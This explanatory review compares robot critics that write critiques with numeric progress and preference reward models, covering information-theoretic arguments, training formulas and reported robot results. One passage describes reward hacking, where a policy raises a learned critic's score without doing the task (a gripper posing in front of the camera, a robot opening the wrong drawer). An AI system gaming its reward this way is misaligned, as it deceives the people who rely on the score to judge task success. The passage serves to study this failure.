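# Critics that explain a robot's errors in words, compared with numeric rewards

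## How robots learn from scores, and what an explanation can add

A robot critic is a model that judges how well a robot carried out a task. Engineers use critics to train robots, to choose between candidate motions and to stop an attempt that is going wrong. Most critics output a number, such as a probability of success or a percentage of completion. Since about 2023, researchers have also built critics that take a video of the attempt and produce a written remark, such as "the gripper closed to the left of the cup". A number can come from the same video, so the remark may not give the robot anything new. Whether it does depends largely on what kind of number it replaces and on what the robot's software can do with a sentence.

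### A gripper that misses a cup

Suppose a robot arm gets the instruction "pick up the cup". It closes its gripper two centimetres to the left of the cup and lifts nothing. The model that chose these motions, called the policy, turns the instruction and what the robot sees into actions. For many arms, an action is a list of seven numbers: three to move the hand, three to turn the wrist and one to open or close the gripper. The record of the attempt, with images, actions and outcome in order, is called a trajectory.

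A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are VLMs extended to output robot actions. So the policy and the critic can both be based on VLMs.

In reinforcement learning, the robot improves by trial and error. It receives a numeric reward, and a training algorithm changes the policy so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The simplest reward is sparse. Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Video-Language Critic*, use one that equals 1 if the robot has solved the task and 0 otherwise. The missed cup earns 0, and so does an attempt in which the arm never moved or knocked the cup onto the floor. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, point out that such a reward cannot separate an action that advanced the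 task from one that changed nothing or undid earlier work. The problem is worst on long tasks, where the robot makes many decisions before it receives any feedback and rarely succeeds.

A dense reward supplies a number at every step, so the hand gets some reward for moving closer to the cup. A dense reward that tracks how far the task has advanced is called a progress reward, and adding this sort of reward to a sparse one is called reward shaping. Good dense rewards are hard to write by hand. *Enhancing Robotic Manipulation with AI Feedback from Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the expert-written dense reward of Meta-World, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks, gave high totals to many failed attempts because the small rewards along the way added up.

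A value function estimates future reward instead of reporting present reward. For a state s and the current policy it is

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards from that moment onward, γ is a discount between 0 and 1, and E is the average over the ways the attempt might continue. An open gripper poised around the cup has a high value even if it has earned nothing yet. Alakuijala and colleagues cite a result that connects the two ideas: finding the best shaping reward is equivalent to learning the value function of the best policy.

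### The two meanings of "critic"

In reinforcement learning, "critic" has long meant a value function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard pairing, in which an actor changes the probabilities of actions and a critic estimates the expected outcome to make the training signal less noisy. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the value function, which keeps training to track a changing policy, from the reward model, which engineers usually hold fixed as a proxy for quality. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) uses both in one robot system. Its reward model scores a proposed stretch of motion, and its "critic" network estimates the value of whatever comes after.

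In the newer sense, a critic is a model that judges behaviour, and there are two kinds. A numeric reward model learns to give a state or a trajectory a number. A generative critic writes text about the behaviour, with or without a score. A system's name may not show which kind it is. Video-Language Critic, for example, is a numeric reward model that compares a video with a caption and outputs a similarity score.

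The same number, such as 0.6, can mean different things when it comes from different reward models. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 robot reward models and sorts them by what their output measures: whether the task is done, how far along it is, which of two attempts is better, or what the policy can still achieve from the current point. Some models, such as VLAC, output the change between two moments instead of a level. The survey puts critics that diagnose failures in a mixed family. One of them is AHA, a VLM that judges whether a subtask succeeded and why.

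### How much a sentence can carry

One argument for explaining errors in words is that a success-or-failure outcome carries little information. Suppose the arm misses because of a constant error in its commands, and each of the seven numbers in an action is too low, right or too high. That makes 3⁷ = 2,187 possible cases, including one with no fault. Identifying the right case takes log₂ 2,187, or about 11.1 bits, where a bit is the answer to a yes/no question that splits the remaining cases in half. A success-or-failure outcome carries at most one bit. Eleven outcomes can distinguish only 2,048 cases, so the robot needs at least 12 trials.

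Twelve trials are enough if the experimenter can design each one to cut the remaining cases in half, but this is rarely possible in practice. If the robot lifts the cup only when it has corrected all seven numbers at once, each failure rules out a single combination, and trying them in random order takes 1,094 trials on average. *Critique-GRPO* (2025), which is about training language models with written critiques, calls this kind of reward a "needle in a haystack". One correct sentence can identify the fault after a single attempt, for example by saying that the hand was too far left and too low and everything else was fine.

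The size of the gap depends on the assumptions, though. If at most one of the seven numbers is wrong, there are only 15 cases, and four ideal trials are enough to identify the right one. A richer number also narrows the gap. A grade from 1 to 5 carries up to 2.3 bits, which lowers the minimum for the full problem to five trials. If the reward gave the exact distance between the robot's action and the correct one, the robot would need eight readings, one for the original action and one after nudging each dimension in turn. The argument for words is therefore strongest when the reward is sparse and several things go wrong together, and it is much weaker when a good dense reward is available.

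*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) states the same intuition mathematically. The learner never sees its reward. After each action, it receives a remark and discards every hypothesis about the task that is inconsistent with that remark. To measure difficulty, the paper defines the "transfer eluder dimension", which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of actions in which feedback on the earlier actions still leaves the reward of the next one uncertain. When the dimension is small, each remark removes much of the uncertainty about the reward.

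Xu and colleagues give the example of a hidden solution of L steps, each chosen from S options. If the learner is rewarded only for a fully correct answer, the dimension grows as S to the power L. Identifying the first wrong step reduces it to S times L, and also supplying the correction for that step reduces it to L. Showing the whole solution makes it constant. For the robot's three options and seven steps, the first three expressions equal 2,187, 21 and 7. They describe how the dimension grows and don't predict how many trials a robot arm would need. The theory covers single actions without a changing physical state, and the algorithm was tested on the games Battleship and Minesweeper, not on robots.

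The proofs depend on conditions that matter just as much for a robot gripper. The feedback must be unbiased, meaning that the true hypothesis fits the remarks, on average, at least as well as any rival. The learner must also be able to tell whether a hypothesis fits a remark. Feedback that consists of random text fails badly and has infinite dimension.

A false sentence can do more harm than a false score. Suppose the critic writes "too far right" about a hand that was two centimetres too far left. If the robot responds by moving another two centimetres left, it will close its gripper four centimetres from the cup. A mistaken score of 0 or 1 also misleads training, but it doesn't steer the next attempt in a particular wrong direction.

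Describing an error accurately doesn't help a policy that has never learned what such descriptions mean, and can make it perform worse. In *RoboThink*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) added a random constant error to all seven action numbers of a simulated arm and had a VLM describe the needed correction. When they appended that description to the instruction of a policy that hadn't been trained on such corrections, its success rate fell from 0.42 to 0.16. The policy had learned to follow task instructions, not corrections such as "push right, slightly".

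### Direction and words are separate things

The count of 2,187 cases does not really compare numbers with words. It compares a verdict with a correction. A list of seven corrections, one per action dimension, would carry the same information as the sentence. Two contrasts are in play, and the missed cup shows all four combinations:

| | As numbers | In words |
|---|---|---|
| How good the attempt was | 0 | "The robot did not pick up the cup." |
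| What to change | 2 cm to the right, 0 for the other six | "Move a little to the right before closing." |

Feedback can be evaluative (how good an attempt was) or directional (what to change), and some remarks fall in between. "Missed grasp" describes a failure mode, the physical cause of the failed action, but not which way the robot should move. In Xu and colleagues' scheme, this remark is an explanation rather than a suggestion, which places it higher on their scale of difficulty.

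RoboThink includes a comparison that nearly isolates the effect of putting the error into words. The VLM estimates the error as numbers, which a template then turns into a sentence. Zhang and colleagues subtracted those numbers directly from the untrained policy's actions and got success rates of 0.84 when the error was the same in every episode and 0.93 when it varied at random. A policy they had trained to read the sentence reached 0.87 and 0.84 in the same two conditions. So most of the benefit came from the direction of the error, and words conveyed it about as well as a vector did. Using the vector, however, requires knowing the robot's action format and the form of the fault, which a critic looking at video may not know.

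The distinction between evaluation and direction is clearest in work on language agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user through text and tools. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains such agents on the replies they get. If a user writes "you should have checked the file first", one model votes on whether the agent's last action was good, bad or neutral, which yields a single number. The model also condenses the reply into a hint. The system then runs the agent again with the hint in its prompt and records how the probability of each token in its earlier answer changes. The training algorithm receives the hint as a long list of numbers, but the feedback is still directional.

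Directional feedback carries more information than a score but is available less often. A reply of "thanks, looks good" can be turned into a score, but it contains no correction, so that turn provides no hint. The Decoder, in *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*, reports results for one simulated user, a student who did not want homework to look machine-written. The agent's personalization score started at 0.17. After eight training steps, it was 0.25 with scores alone, 0.25 with hints alone and 0.76 with both. Hints alone reached 0.72 after sixteen steps. This single simulation, which used a small language model, suggests that hints work best alongside scores rather than in place of them.

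### Where the text goes

How a critique can help a robot depends on which part of the system receives it. In some designs, the critic reasons in text before scoring and passes on only the score. ProcVLM, one of the models in Liang and colleagues' survey, lists the remaining actions and then derives a progress value from the list. Writing the list can help the score account for the right object and destination, but if the list is wrong, the score will smoothly track progress through the wrong procedure.

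Other designs convert the critique itself into a reward, for instance by encoding the text as a vector and computing a number from it. In both arrangements, the policy still learns only from numbers. A comment that the hand was too far left can help only by making those numbers more accurate or more frequent.

A critique can also go to a planner, a language model that chooses the robot's next step or writes its next instruction. After "the gripper closed to the left of the cup", the planner might instruct the robot to try again from a different side. The planner receives the whole critique, but only what fits into an instruction affects the robot's motion, so this method works well when the robot picks the wrong object but poorly when it misses by two centimetres.

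Finally, the policy can take the text as an input. An early version appears in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024), where the policy generates its reasoning as text before it acts. A person could interrupt once per attempt with a correction in everyday language, and ChatGPT rewrote the policy's reasoning to match. Success on the hardest tasks rose by 48%. RoboThink replaces the person with a VLM and trains the policy to take the VLM's text as input.

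### Words that mean two things: sample efficiency and accuracy

"Sample efficiency" is results per unit of data, and the data can be robot trials or labelled examples for training the critic. Alakuijala and colleagues report that their reward model gave a threefold gain over a sparse reward alone, counted in steps the simulated robot took. That count excludes the 2,000 videos of successful attempts and 1,600 of failed ones used to train the reward model beforehand. A critic may also be called sample-efficient because it learned from few labelled examples, but the robot that trains with it may still need just as many trials.

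"Accuracy" is similarly ambiguous, since it can refer to the critic's judgements or to the robot's success. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) measures it as agreement with human annotators, who labelled 400 robot actions by outcome and, for failures, by failure mode. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026) reports critic accuracy and robot success separately. Its fine-tuned critic became substantially better at telling success from failure on recorded attempts, but using it to choose between predicted futures raised the robot's success rate more modestly, by 11% on real tasks and 5.9% in simulation.

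A higher score can come with worse behaviour, because training reinforces whatever the critic rewards. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the critic's score without doing the task. A gripper might learn to stop between the camera and the cup, so that it appears to be grasping the cup. The critic's error is then a false positive, because it scores a failed attempt as a success or as progress. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet using scores from a learned visual reward model. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, and attempts that failed by opening a different drawer rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion also raised success, but without a clear rise in wrong-drawer failures, a difference that the success rate alone would not have shown.

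If a system turns written critiques into a score and trains a policy on it, the policy can exploit errors in the critiques as it would errors in any other score. A policy that only reads corrections while it works has less opportunity to do this, because it isn't rewarded for favorable critiques, but it will still act on a false correction.

### History: from human comparisons to CriticGPT

Learned rewards of this kind go back to human preference comparisons. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues had people choose the better of two clips of behaviour and fitted a reward model to the choices. By 2023 researchers had fine-tuned VLMs as success detectors, which judged whether a video showed a completed task, and other systems soon used VLMs instead of people to make the pairwise comparisons. In 2024 Liu and colleagues presented CriticGPT, which added a written analysis. Given videos of two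 attempts at the same task, it described how they differed and then chose the better one. Liu and colleagues used only the choices, not the written analysis, to fit a numeric reward model. They applied the standard rule that the probability of preferring attempt A to attempt B is exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)), where R is an attempt's total reward. A policy then learned from the rewards that model produced.

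CriticGPT is a version of LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, fine-tuned on 24,000 examples from 16 Meta-World tasks. Scripts wrote the analyses in these examples by filling in templates with facts from the simulator, such as the distance to the goal. On test tasks, CriticGPT chose the better of two attempts 99.9% of the time, compared with 41.2% for LLaVA-1.5 before fine-tuning. When the two attempts were similar in quality, the finished model was right 70.6% of the time, while versions from earlier in training were right 50% to 55% of the time, about the same as guessing.

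Policies trained on the resulting reward did better than policies trained on a sparse reward on most tasks, including some absent from the fine-tuning data. Their progress levelled off late in training, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the numeric reward model no longer ranking attempts correctly. They ran no experiment that kept the choices but removed the written analysis, so we can't tell from the results whether the words contributed to the gain.

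## Numeric reward models for robots: GVL, VLAC, RoboReward and Robometer

When training uses only a critic's verdict, as it did with CriticGPT, an engineer can skip the written analysis and build a model that scores video directly. Several groups did this between 2024 and 2026, and robots trained on these scores improved a great deal. These models are a much stronger baseline for written criticism than a reward of 0 or 1.

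### Getting a progress score from an untrained model

Most of these models estimate progress, from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at the end. Researchers can turn a recording of a successful attempt into labelled data without annotating it by hand if they assume that progress rises steadily with time. Frame t of a video with T frames then has progress t/T, so frame 30 of 100 gets 0.3. The assumption is crude because the arm may pause or fumble.

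*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) introduced Generative Value Learning (GVL), which requires no training. The user gives a general-purpose VLM the task instruction and 30 frames from a video, and the VLM writes a completion percentage for each frame. When the frames are in order, the percentages tend to rise steadily whatever the robot is doing. GVL therefore shuffles the frames so that the VLM has to judge each one by what it shows rather than by its position. It also marks which frame came first, because shuffled frames of a drawer opening could otherwise be mistaken for frames of a drawer closing.

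Ma and colleagues tested this with value-order correlation (VOC), which compares the order of the predicted values with the true order of the frames in a successful video. A VOC of 1 means the two orders match, and −1 means they are exactly reversed. GVL with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the VLM got mostly high scores on 1,000 videos from 50 robot datasets.

It worked much less well with open models. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, measured a VOC of 0.32 for GVL with the open model Qwen3-VL-8B and about 0 with another, Molmo2-8B. They suspected that these models understood the videos but were bad at writing numbers. Their own method, TOPReward, never has the VLM write a percentage. It supplies the video up to moment t, followed by a statement that the robot completes the task, and reads off the probability that the VLM's next token would be "True":

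r_t = log p("True" | frames 1 to t, instruction).

If that probability rises from 0.01 early in the video to 0.5 near the end, the score rises from −4.6 to −0.7. Repeating the calculation on longer and longer portions of the video gives a progress curve.

The same Qwen model had a VOC of 0.94 with TOPReward. This is some of the best evidence against putting text between the video and the score, because it suggests that a VLM can lose information about progress when it writes it down. However, the two methods also differ in frame order, since GVL shuffles the frames and TOPReward doesn't. TOPReward is also sensitive to prompt format. It did worse than GVL on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which imposes a chat format (0.43 against 0.57, on a different set of videos).

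Chen and colleagues tested whether the score rises only because the video gets longer. They scored 150 successful videos with the correct instruction and then with instructions from other tasks. The average score fell from −1.68 to −5.04, meaning the typical probability of "True" dropped from about 19% to 0.6%. So the score depends on the instruction, but it can still be noisy for tasks that need precise alignment or involve small objects.

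### Teaching a model what failure looks like

VOC is calculated on successful videos, but a robot in training fails often, and its reward model has to recognise those failures. Most robot datasets contain few failures, so VLAC, RoboReward and Robometer all create artificial ones from successful recordings.

VLAC, from Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, compares two images of the same task. It outputs the change in progress between them, which can be negative, and separately judges whether the task is done. For frames i and i + Δt of a successful video, the training label is

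c = Δt / (T − i),

the share of the remaining work that the robot completed between the two frames. Going from frame 50 to frame 60 of 100 gives 10/50 = 0.2. With the images swapped, the label is −10/40 = −0.25, so every successful video also provides examples of a task being undone. Pairs of images that barely differ get a label of 0. Zhai and colleagues also attached an instruction from some other task to 5% of the pairs and labelled those 0, because progress on the wrong task shouldn't count.

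RoboReward gives one score from 1 to 5 to a whole attempt. A 1 means that nothing relevant to the task has changed, a 3 means that the robot made good progress but missed major requirements, and a 5 means that it met all of them. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) creates low-scoring examples by keeping successful videos and changing the instructions. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is "clean the pot on the stove", and a partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf. The paper also creates them by cutting videos off before the robot has finished.

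Language is used here only to prepare the data. A VLM described each video, language models proposed new instructions, and a further check rejected bad labels. Lee and colleagues considered this process too slow to run while a robot trains, so they used its output to train models that give a score in a single pass. Without the artificial failures, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on the five-point scale.

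The larger RoboReward model, with 8 billion parameters, had an average error of 0.67 on 2,831 examples that people had checked. GPT-5 mini averaged 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model specialised for robotics, averaged 0.91. All the general-purpose models in this comparison date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Real failures are harder to label than artificial ones. If the robot lifts a cup, drops it and reaches for it again, it isn't obvious what its progress was at each moment. It is easy to say, however, that a successful attempt at the same task was better. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) used this in *Robometer*, which learns from comparisons as well as progress labels. During training, the model receives two videos and one instruction. It estimates progress and completion at each frame of the first video and predicts which of the two did the task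 better. Training minimises the sum of three errors:

L = L_progress + L_success + L_preference.

The model can therefore learn from an unlabelled failure through the comparison alone. The training set has more than a million trajectories from 21 types of robot and includes videos partly run backwards to imitate a robot undoing its work. Once trained, the model needs only one video to produce a progress score.

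An ablation (a test that removes parts of a system to see what they contribute) shows why failures matter. A version trained on progress alone followed successful attempts almost perfectly, with a VOC of 0.93 on videos from new scenes, but was poor at telling success from failure. When it ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, its agreement with the true ranking was only 0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1. Adding comparisons raised the agreement to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64, while VOC hardly changed.

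That makes VOC a weak basis for choosing a reward model, and the published figures also conflict. Liang and colleagues measured a VOC of 0.94 for Robometer and 0.40 for TOPReward on new scenes. Chen and colleagues, using other videos and a slightly different correlation formula, measured 0.86 for Robometer and 0.94 for TOPReward. They also tested how well each model separated successful from failed attempts. Given a random success and a random failure, TOPReward with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored the success higher about 94% of the time, compared with 93% for Robometer. Because each team's method came first in its own tests, results from robots trained on the scores are more informative.

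### From progress to a training signal

The simplest way to turn a progress score p into a reward is to subtract the previous score from the current one:

r_t = p_t − p_(t−1).

VLAC outputs this kind of change in progress directly. Subtraction matters because a robot rewarded for its progress level at every step could earn more by hovering near the goal than by finishing. When the reward is the change in progress, hovering earns nothing, and the rewards for moving forward and then back cancel out.

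Take the robot from the previous section that closes its gripper to the left of a cup, and suppose that this time it recovers. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onward, without discounting. The advantage compares what happened with what the value function V predicted:

A_t = r_t + V(s_t) − V(s_(t−1)),

where s_(t−1) is the situation before step t and s_t the situation after it. Because the rewards are changes in progress, current progress plus V equals the progress that the robot can expect to have made by the end of the attempt. The advantage is the change in that expectation. Suppose it starts at 0.70:

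| Step | Progress after step | Reward | Return from this step | Expected final progress | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Moves hand to cup | 0.4 | +0.4 | 1.0 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| 2. Closes gripper too far left | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| 3. Reopens and moves right | 0.7 | +0.4 | 0.7 | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| 4. Closes gripper and lifts cup | 1.0 | +0.3 | 0.3 | 1.00 | +0.05 |

In step 1, for example, V falls from 0.7 to 0.4 as some of the predicted reward arrives, so the advantage is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.7 = 0.1.

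With a single reward of 1 for success, every step would have a return of 1, including the missed grasp. Even with progress rewards, the missed grasp has a return of +0.6, because the robot went on to succeed. Only the advantage, which is −0.20, shows that it was a mistake. A good numeric system can therefore show when the robot went wrong and roughly how serious the error was. But the advantage would also have been −0.20 if the gripper had closed equally far to the right, so it doesn't show which way to move.

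The usual next step is to make actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The VLAC paper does this with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

An alternative is to give the policy the advantage as an input. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence trained a VLA called *π∗0.6* this way. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. Every step before the end costs 1 point and a failed attempt incurs a large penalty, so the value function learns to estimate how many steps remain until success. The advantage of an action at time t covers a stretch of N steps:

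A_t = r_t + … + r_(t+N−1) + V(o_(t+N)) − V(o_t),

where o is what the robot observes. If A_t is above a threshold chosen for the task, the training example includes the text "Advantage: positive", and otherwise it includes "Advantage: negative". The policy learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, together with their labels. When the robot is working, it receives the positive label, which makes it favour the kind of action that did better than expected. With a threshold of zero, step 2 in the table would get the negative label and the other three steps the positive one.

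This avoids a problem with PPO, which requires the probability of each action under the policy. That probability is hard to calculate for policies like *π∗0.6*, which produce continuous motion by gradually refining random noise. It also keeps failed attempts useful as examples of what "negative" means. On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

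Although the label is text, it carries only one bit, which rates the robot's behavior without indicating how to correct it. The success is also little evidence of how well VLMs judge, because people provided the outcome labels.

### What robots gained from the scores

Zhai and colleagues tested VLAC on a real arm with one front-facing camera. The arm had to scoop rice into a cooker, unfold a mat, move a bowl from a tray to a plate, and sweep rubbish off a table into a bin. A 2-billion-parameter version of VLAC served as the policy, and an 8-billion-parameter version supplied the rewards. The policy started from nearly 100 demonstrations recorded by remote control. The success rate rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 practice attempts.

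The researchers then added three kinds of human help. In "return and explore", an operator put the robot and objects back into positions where it often failed. In "human-guided exploration", the operator demonstrated a solution when the robot couldn't find one. "Demonstration replay" mixed a stock of human examples into training from the start. The final success rates were:

| Task | No help | Return and explore | Human-guided exploration | Demonstration replay |
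|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping rubbish | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moving a bowl | 80% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Unfolding a mat | 80% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Scooping rice | 100% | 80% | 100% | 70% |
| Average of the four | 87.5% | 90% | 97.5% | 92.5% |

Each figure for a single task comes from 10 trials, so a difference of 10 percentage points is one trial. (Zhai and colleagues give the average for "return and explore" as 95%, which doesn't match their own results for the four tasks.) The gain in speed may matter more than the final rates. Human help improved sample efficiency, measured in robot attempts, by about 50%. Every condition used VLAC's rewards, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the improvement came from progress scores and how much a simple success-or-failure reward would have achieved.

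Numeric rewards also make it easy to pool experience from several robots. When eight robots learned the bowl task together, each needed 64 attempts to reach 80% success, which took about 25 minutes. With four robots, each needed 147 attempts, and with two, each needed 325. The combined total was 650 attempts for two robots, 588 for four and 512 for eight, so adding robots reduced the training time far more than the amount of data needed.

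Lee and colleagues compared their model's rewards with a person's. They trained an arm to put a toy monkey on a towel and to open a drawer, and tested it over 20 trials:

| Source of reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

The person marked each attempt only as a success or a failure, while the two models used the whole scale from 1 to 5. So an accurate binary reward did better than a more detailed but less accurate one. In simulation, too, a reward model's accuracy correlated strongly (0.83) with the success of the policy trained on it.

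A more detailed score still helps when a model has to learn the reward. In the same simulated tasks, policies trained on a learned five-level score improved almost as fast as those trained on the simulator's own success signal, but policies trained on a learned success-or-failure score did much worse. This may be because mistaking a 4 for a 5 does less damage than mistaking a failure for a success.

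Much of Robometer's lead over RoboReward on a real robot came from RoboReward's false positives. In one task, training with Robometer's rewards raised a pretrained policy's success rate from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes, while training with RoboReward's raised it to 55%. RoboReward often gave its maximum score when the arm picked up the wrong object, and the system then ended the attempt and reinforced the mistake. On a two-stage task, training with Robometer's rewards raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, while training with RoboReward's did not improve it. Liang and colleagues used the smaller, 4-billion-parameter RoboReward model to give step-by-step rewards, although its developers had designed it to score finished attempts.

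The clearest test of dense against sparse rewards was in simulation. Liang and colleagues chose two tasks that a policy could eventually master with a sparse reward, so that they could compare learning speed instead of final success. With Robometer's dense rewards, the policy was two to four times as sample-efficient as with the sparse reward.

A progress score can help even without trial and error. Chen and colleagues collected 50 demonstrations of each of six tasks and trained a policy to imitate them, giving more weight to moments where TOPReward's score rose. Over 60 test trials, with partial credit for completed subtasks, the policy earned 40.7 points out of 60, compared with 28.7 for a policy that gave every moment equal weight. The weighting required neither new labels nor reward model training.

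### What a number leaves out

Numeric rewards have practical advantages that will be hard to match with written feedback. VLAC returns a reward in under a tenth of a second, and the value function behind *π∗0.6* is small enough to run throughout training with little extra compute. Standard algorithms can use either output directly. A sentence takes longer to generate, and another part of the system has to interpret it before the robot can benefit.

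But a score can only rank what the robot has already tried. If every attempt to grasp the cup misses in the same way, the training algorithm can learn little from the rewards. Zhai and colleagues found that when their robot went for some time without finding a successful motion, the policy quickly deteriorated and almost never recovered, so they had a person demonstrate the missing step. Amin and colleagues also let experts take over during an attempt, and automatically labelled those corrections as positive. They thought the corrections mainly fixed large mistakes and helped the robot find behaviour that it wouldn't have discovered alone.

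Two of the most successful numeric systems did receive directional feedback, but it came from people moving the robot, not from the reward. A critic that could reliably write corrections such as "move a little to the right before closing" might fill this gap, doing part of the operator's job at any hour and on any number of robots. A fair test would compare such a critic with a good progress reward plus occasional human help.

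Fei, Yu and colleagues, who introduced the World Critic Model in *WCM* (July 2026), argue that a single number also gives the value function itself too little to learn from. Value functions for VLAs usually receive one image at a time, and a still image of a gripper beside a cup doesn't show whether the gripper is approaching or moving away. Fei and colleagues say that supplying several recent images isn't enough to fix this, because training the network to predict one final return does little to make it learn how the images are connected.

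Their solution is to have the network predict the future as well. It turns each image into a list of numbers, z, and uses the recent images, the instruction and the robot's action to predict the next list. The training error is

L = (V̂_t − G_t)² + λ‖ẑ_(t+1) − z_(t+1)‖² + ηR,

where V̂ is the predicted value, G the actual return and ẑ the predicted next list. R is a penalty that keeps the network from making the prediction trivial by giving every image the same list, and λ and η set the weights of the two added terms. Each step of an attempt now supplies a whole list of targets instead of one.

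The benefit varied widely between policies. In the simulator ManiSkill, Fei and colleagues compared training the VLA π0.5 with a standard value function and with their own. Theirs raised success from 90.9% to 91.9% under familiar conditions and from 49.3% to 64.4% under unfamiliar ones. For another VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, success rose from 97.7% to 99.0% under familiar conditions and from 77.1% to 77.9% under unfamiliar ones. The larger gain, for π0.5 under unfamiliar conditions, shows that a critic can get a richer training signal without words. However, the added information stays inside the value function, and the policy still learns only from the advantage.

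## Reward models that write reasons before a score: EQA-RM and SOLE-R1

Words can also give a reward model more to learn from, even if the robot receives only the score. EQA-RM and SOLE-R1 both write about a video before scoring it. EQA-RM grades answers to questions about a building, and SOLE-R1 grades a robot arm's progress while the arm is learning.

### What EQA-RM grades

In embodied question answering, an agent looks around a building and answers a question such as "Where is the black backpack?" Evaluations of these agents mostly check the final answer, so a lucky guess scores as high as a careful search. *EQA-RM* (Chen, Tan and Chen, 2025) introduces a model that also grades how the agent reached its answer. The model takes in the question, the answer, the agent's reasoning trace (a step-by-step account of what it saw and concluded) and five frames from a video of the building, which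 serves as the agent's memory. It outputs a written critique and a score from 0 to 10.

In the backpack example, the agent answered that the backpack was on the floor next to the chair, while the reference answer put it next to the bed. EQA-RM's critique placed it between the bed and the chair, and its score of 7 matched the label.

The videos came from OpenEQA, an existing dataset that draws on two collections of indoor scans, ScanNet and HM3D. No agent moved through a building in this work. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose VLM, wrote answers and reasoning traces from the videos, including some deliberately wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro then gave each response a reference score, weighted 60% on how well the answer matched the true one and 40% on the quality of the reasoning. People checked these scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the true answer in its prompt, which EQA-RM never has, so Chen and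 colleagues used its scores as labels but didn't train on its critiques.

EQA-RM reserves 697 ScanNet examples for training. The remaining examples form a benchmark called EQARewardBench, with 713 from ScanNet and 823 from HM3D. The paper gives the total as 1,546, but the two parts add up to 1,536. Because the training set contains nothing from HM3D, the HM3D part tests whether the model still works on unfamiliar buildings.

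### Two stages of training

EQA-RM started as Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open VLM. The first training stage, rejective fine-tuning, mainly teaches it the output format. Another language model writes several critiques and scores for each training example without seeing the true answer. Chen and colleagues discard any evaluation whose score is too far from the label. They also discard an example as too easy if all its evaluations are right.

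Suppose the label is 7 and the four candidate scores are 3, 6, 7 and 10. With a tolerance of two points, the filter keeps the evaluations that gave 6 and 7, and EQA-RM learns to reproduce them, including their critiques. Because the filter uses only the score, it can keep a critique that misdescribes the video if the score is close enough to the label.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes eight evaluations of the same example. Each earns one point for following the format, plus an accuracy reward for how close its score s is to the label s*:

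R_acc = 1 − ((s − s*)/10)².

An error of two points costs 0.04, and an error of five points costs 0.25. GRPO then calculates an advantage by comparing each evaluation's total reward R_i with the rest of its group:

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R).

Training treats the critique and the score as one piece of text, so here too it reinforces or discourages a critique based on the score that follows.

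Chen and colleagues added a contrastive reward to make the model use the evidence. They separately shuffled the video frames, masked patches of the images, and jumbled the steps of the agent's reasoning trace. For each alteration, the model receives a bonus of 0.1 if its accuracy reward on the original input, averaged over a batch, is at least 95% of its reward on the altered input.

The published formulas don't fully explain how this could work. A model that ignored the order of the frames would score equally well on shuffled ones and would still pass the 95% test. The bonus is also the same for every evaluation in a batch, except those that miss the label by the full ten points, so it should cancel out when GRPO subtracts the group average. Yet the paper's ablations credit the bonuses with almost all of the improvement, which suggests that the code differs from the formulas or that something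 else changed between the runs:

| Training | Scores within 2 points of the label |
|---|---|
| None (Qwen2-VL-2B) | 33.1% |
| Rejective fine-tuning only | 31.7% |
| Both stages, no contrastive bonus | 32.7% |
| Both stages, bonus for jumbled reasoning only | 42.4% |
| Both stages, all three bonuses | 42.5% |

The jumbled reasoning in this table is the agent's trace, which is part of EQA-RM's input. None of the ablations trains EQA-RM to output a score without a critique, so the experiments don't show whether writing reasons made its scores more accurate.

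### Sampling several critiques

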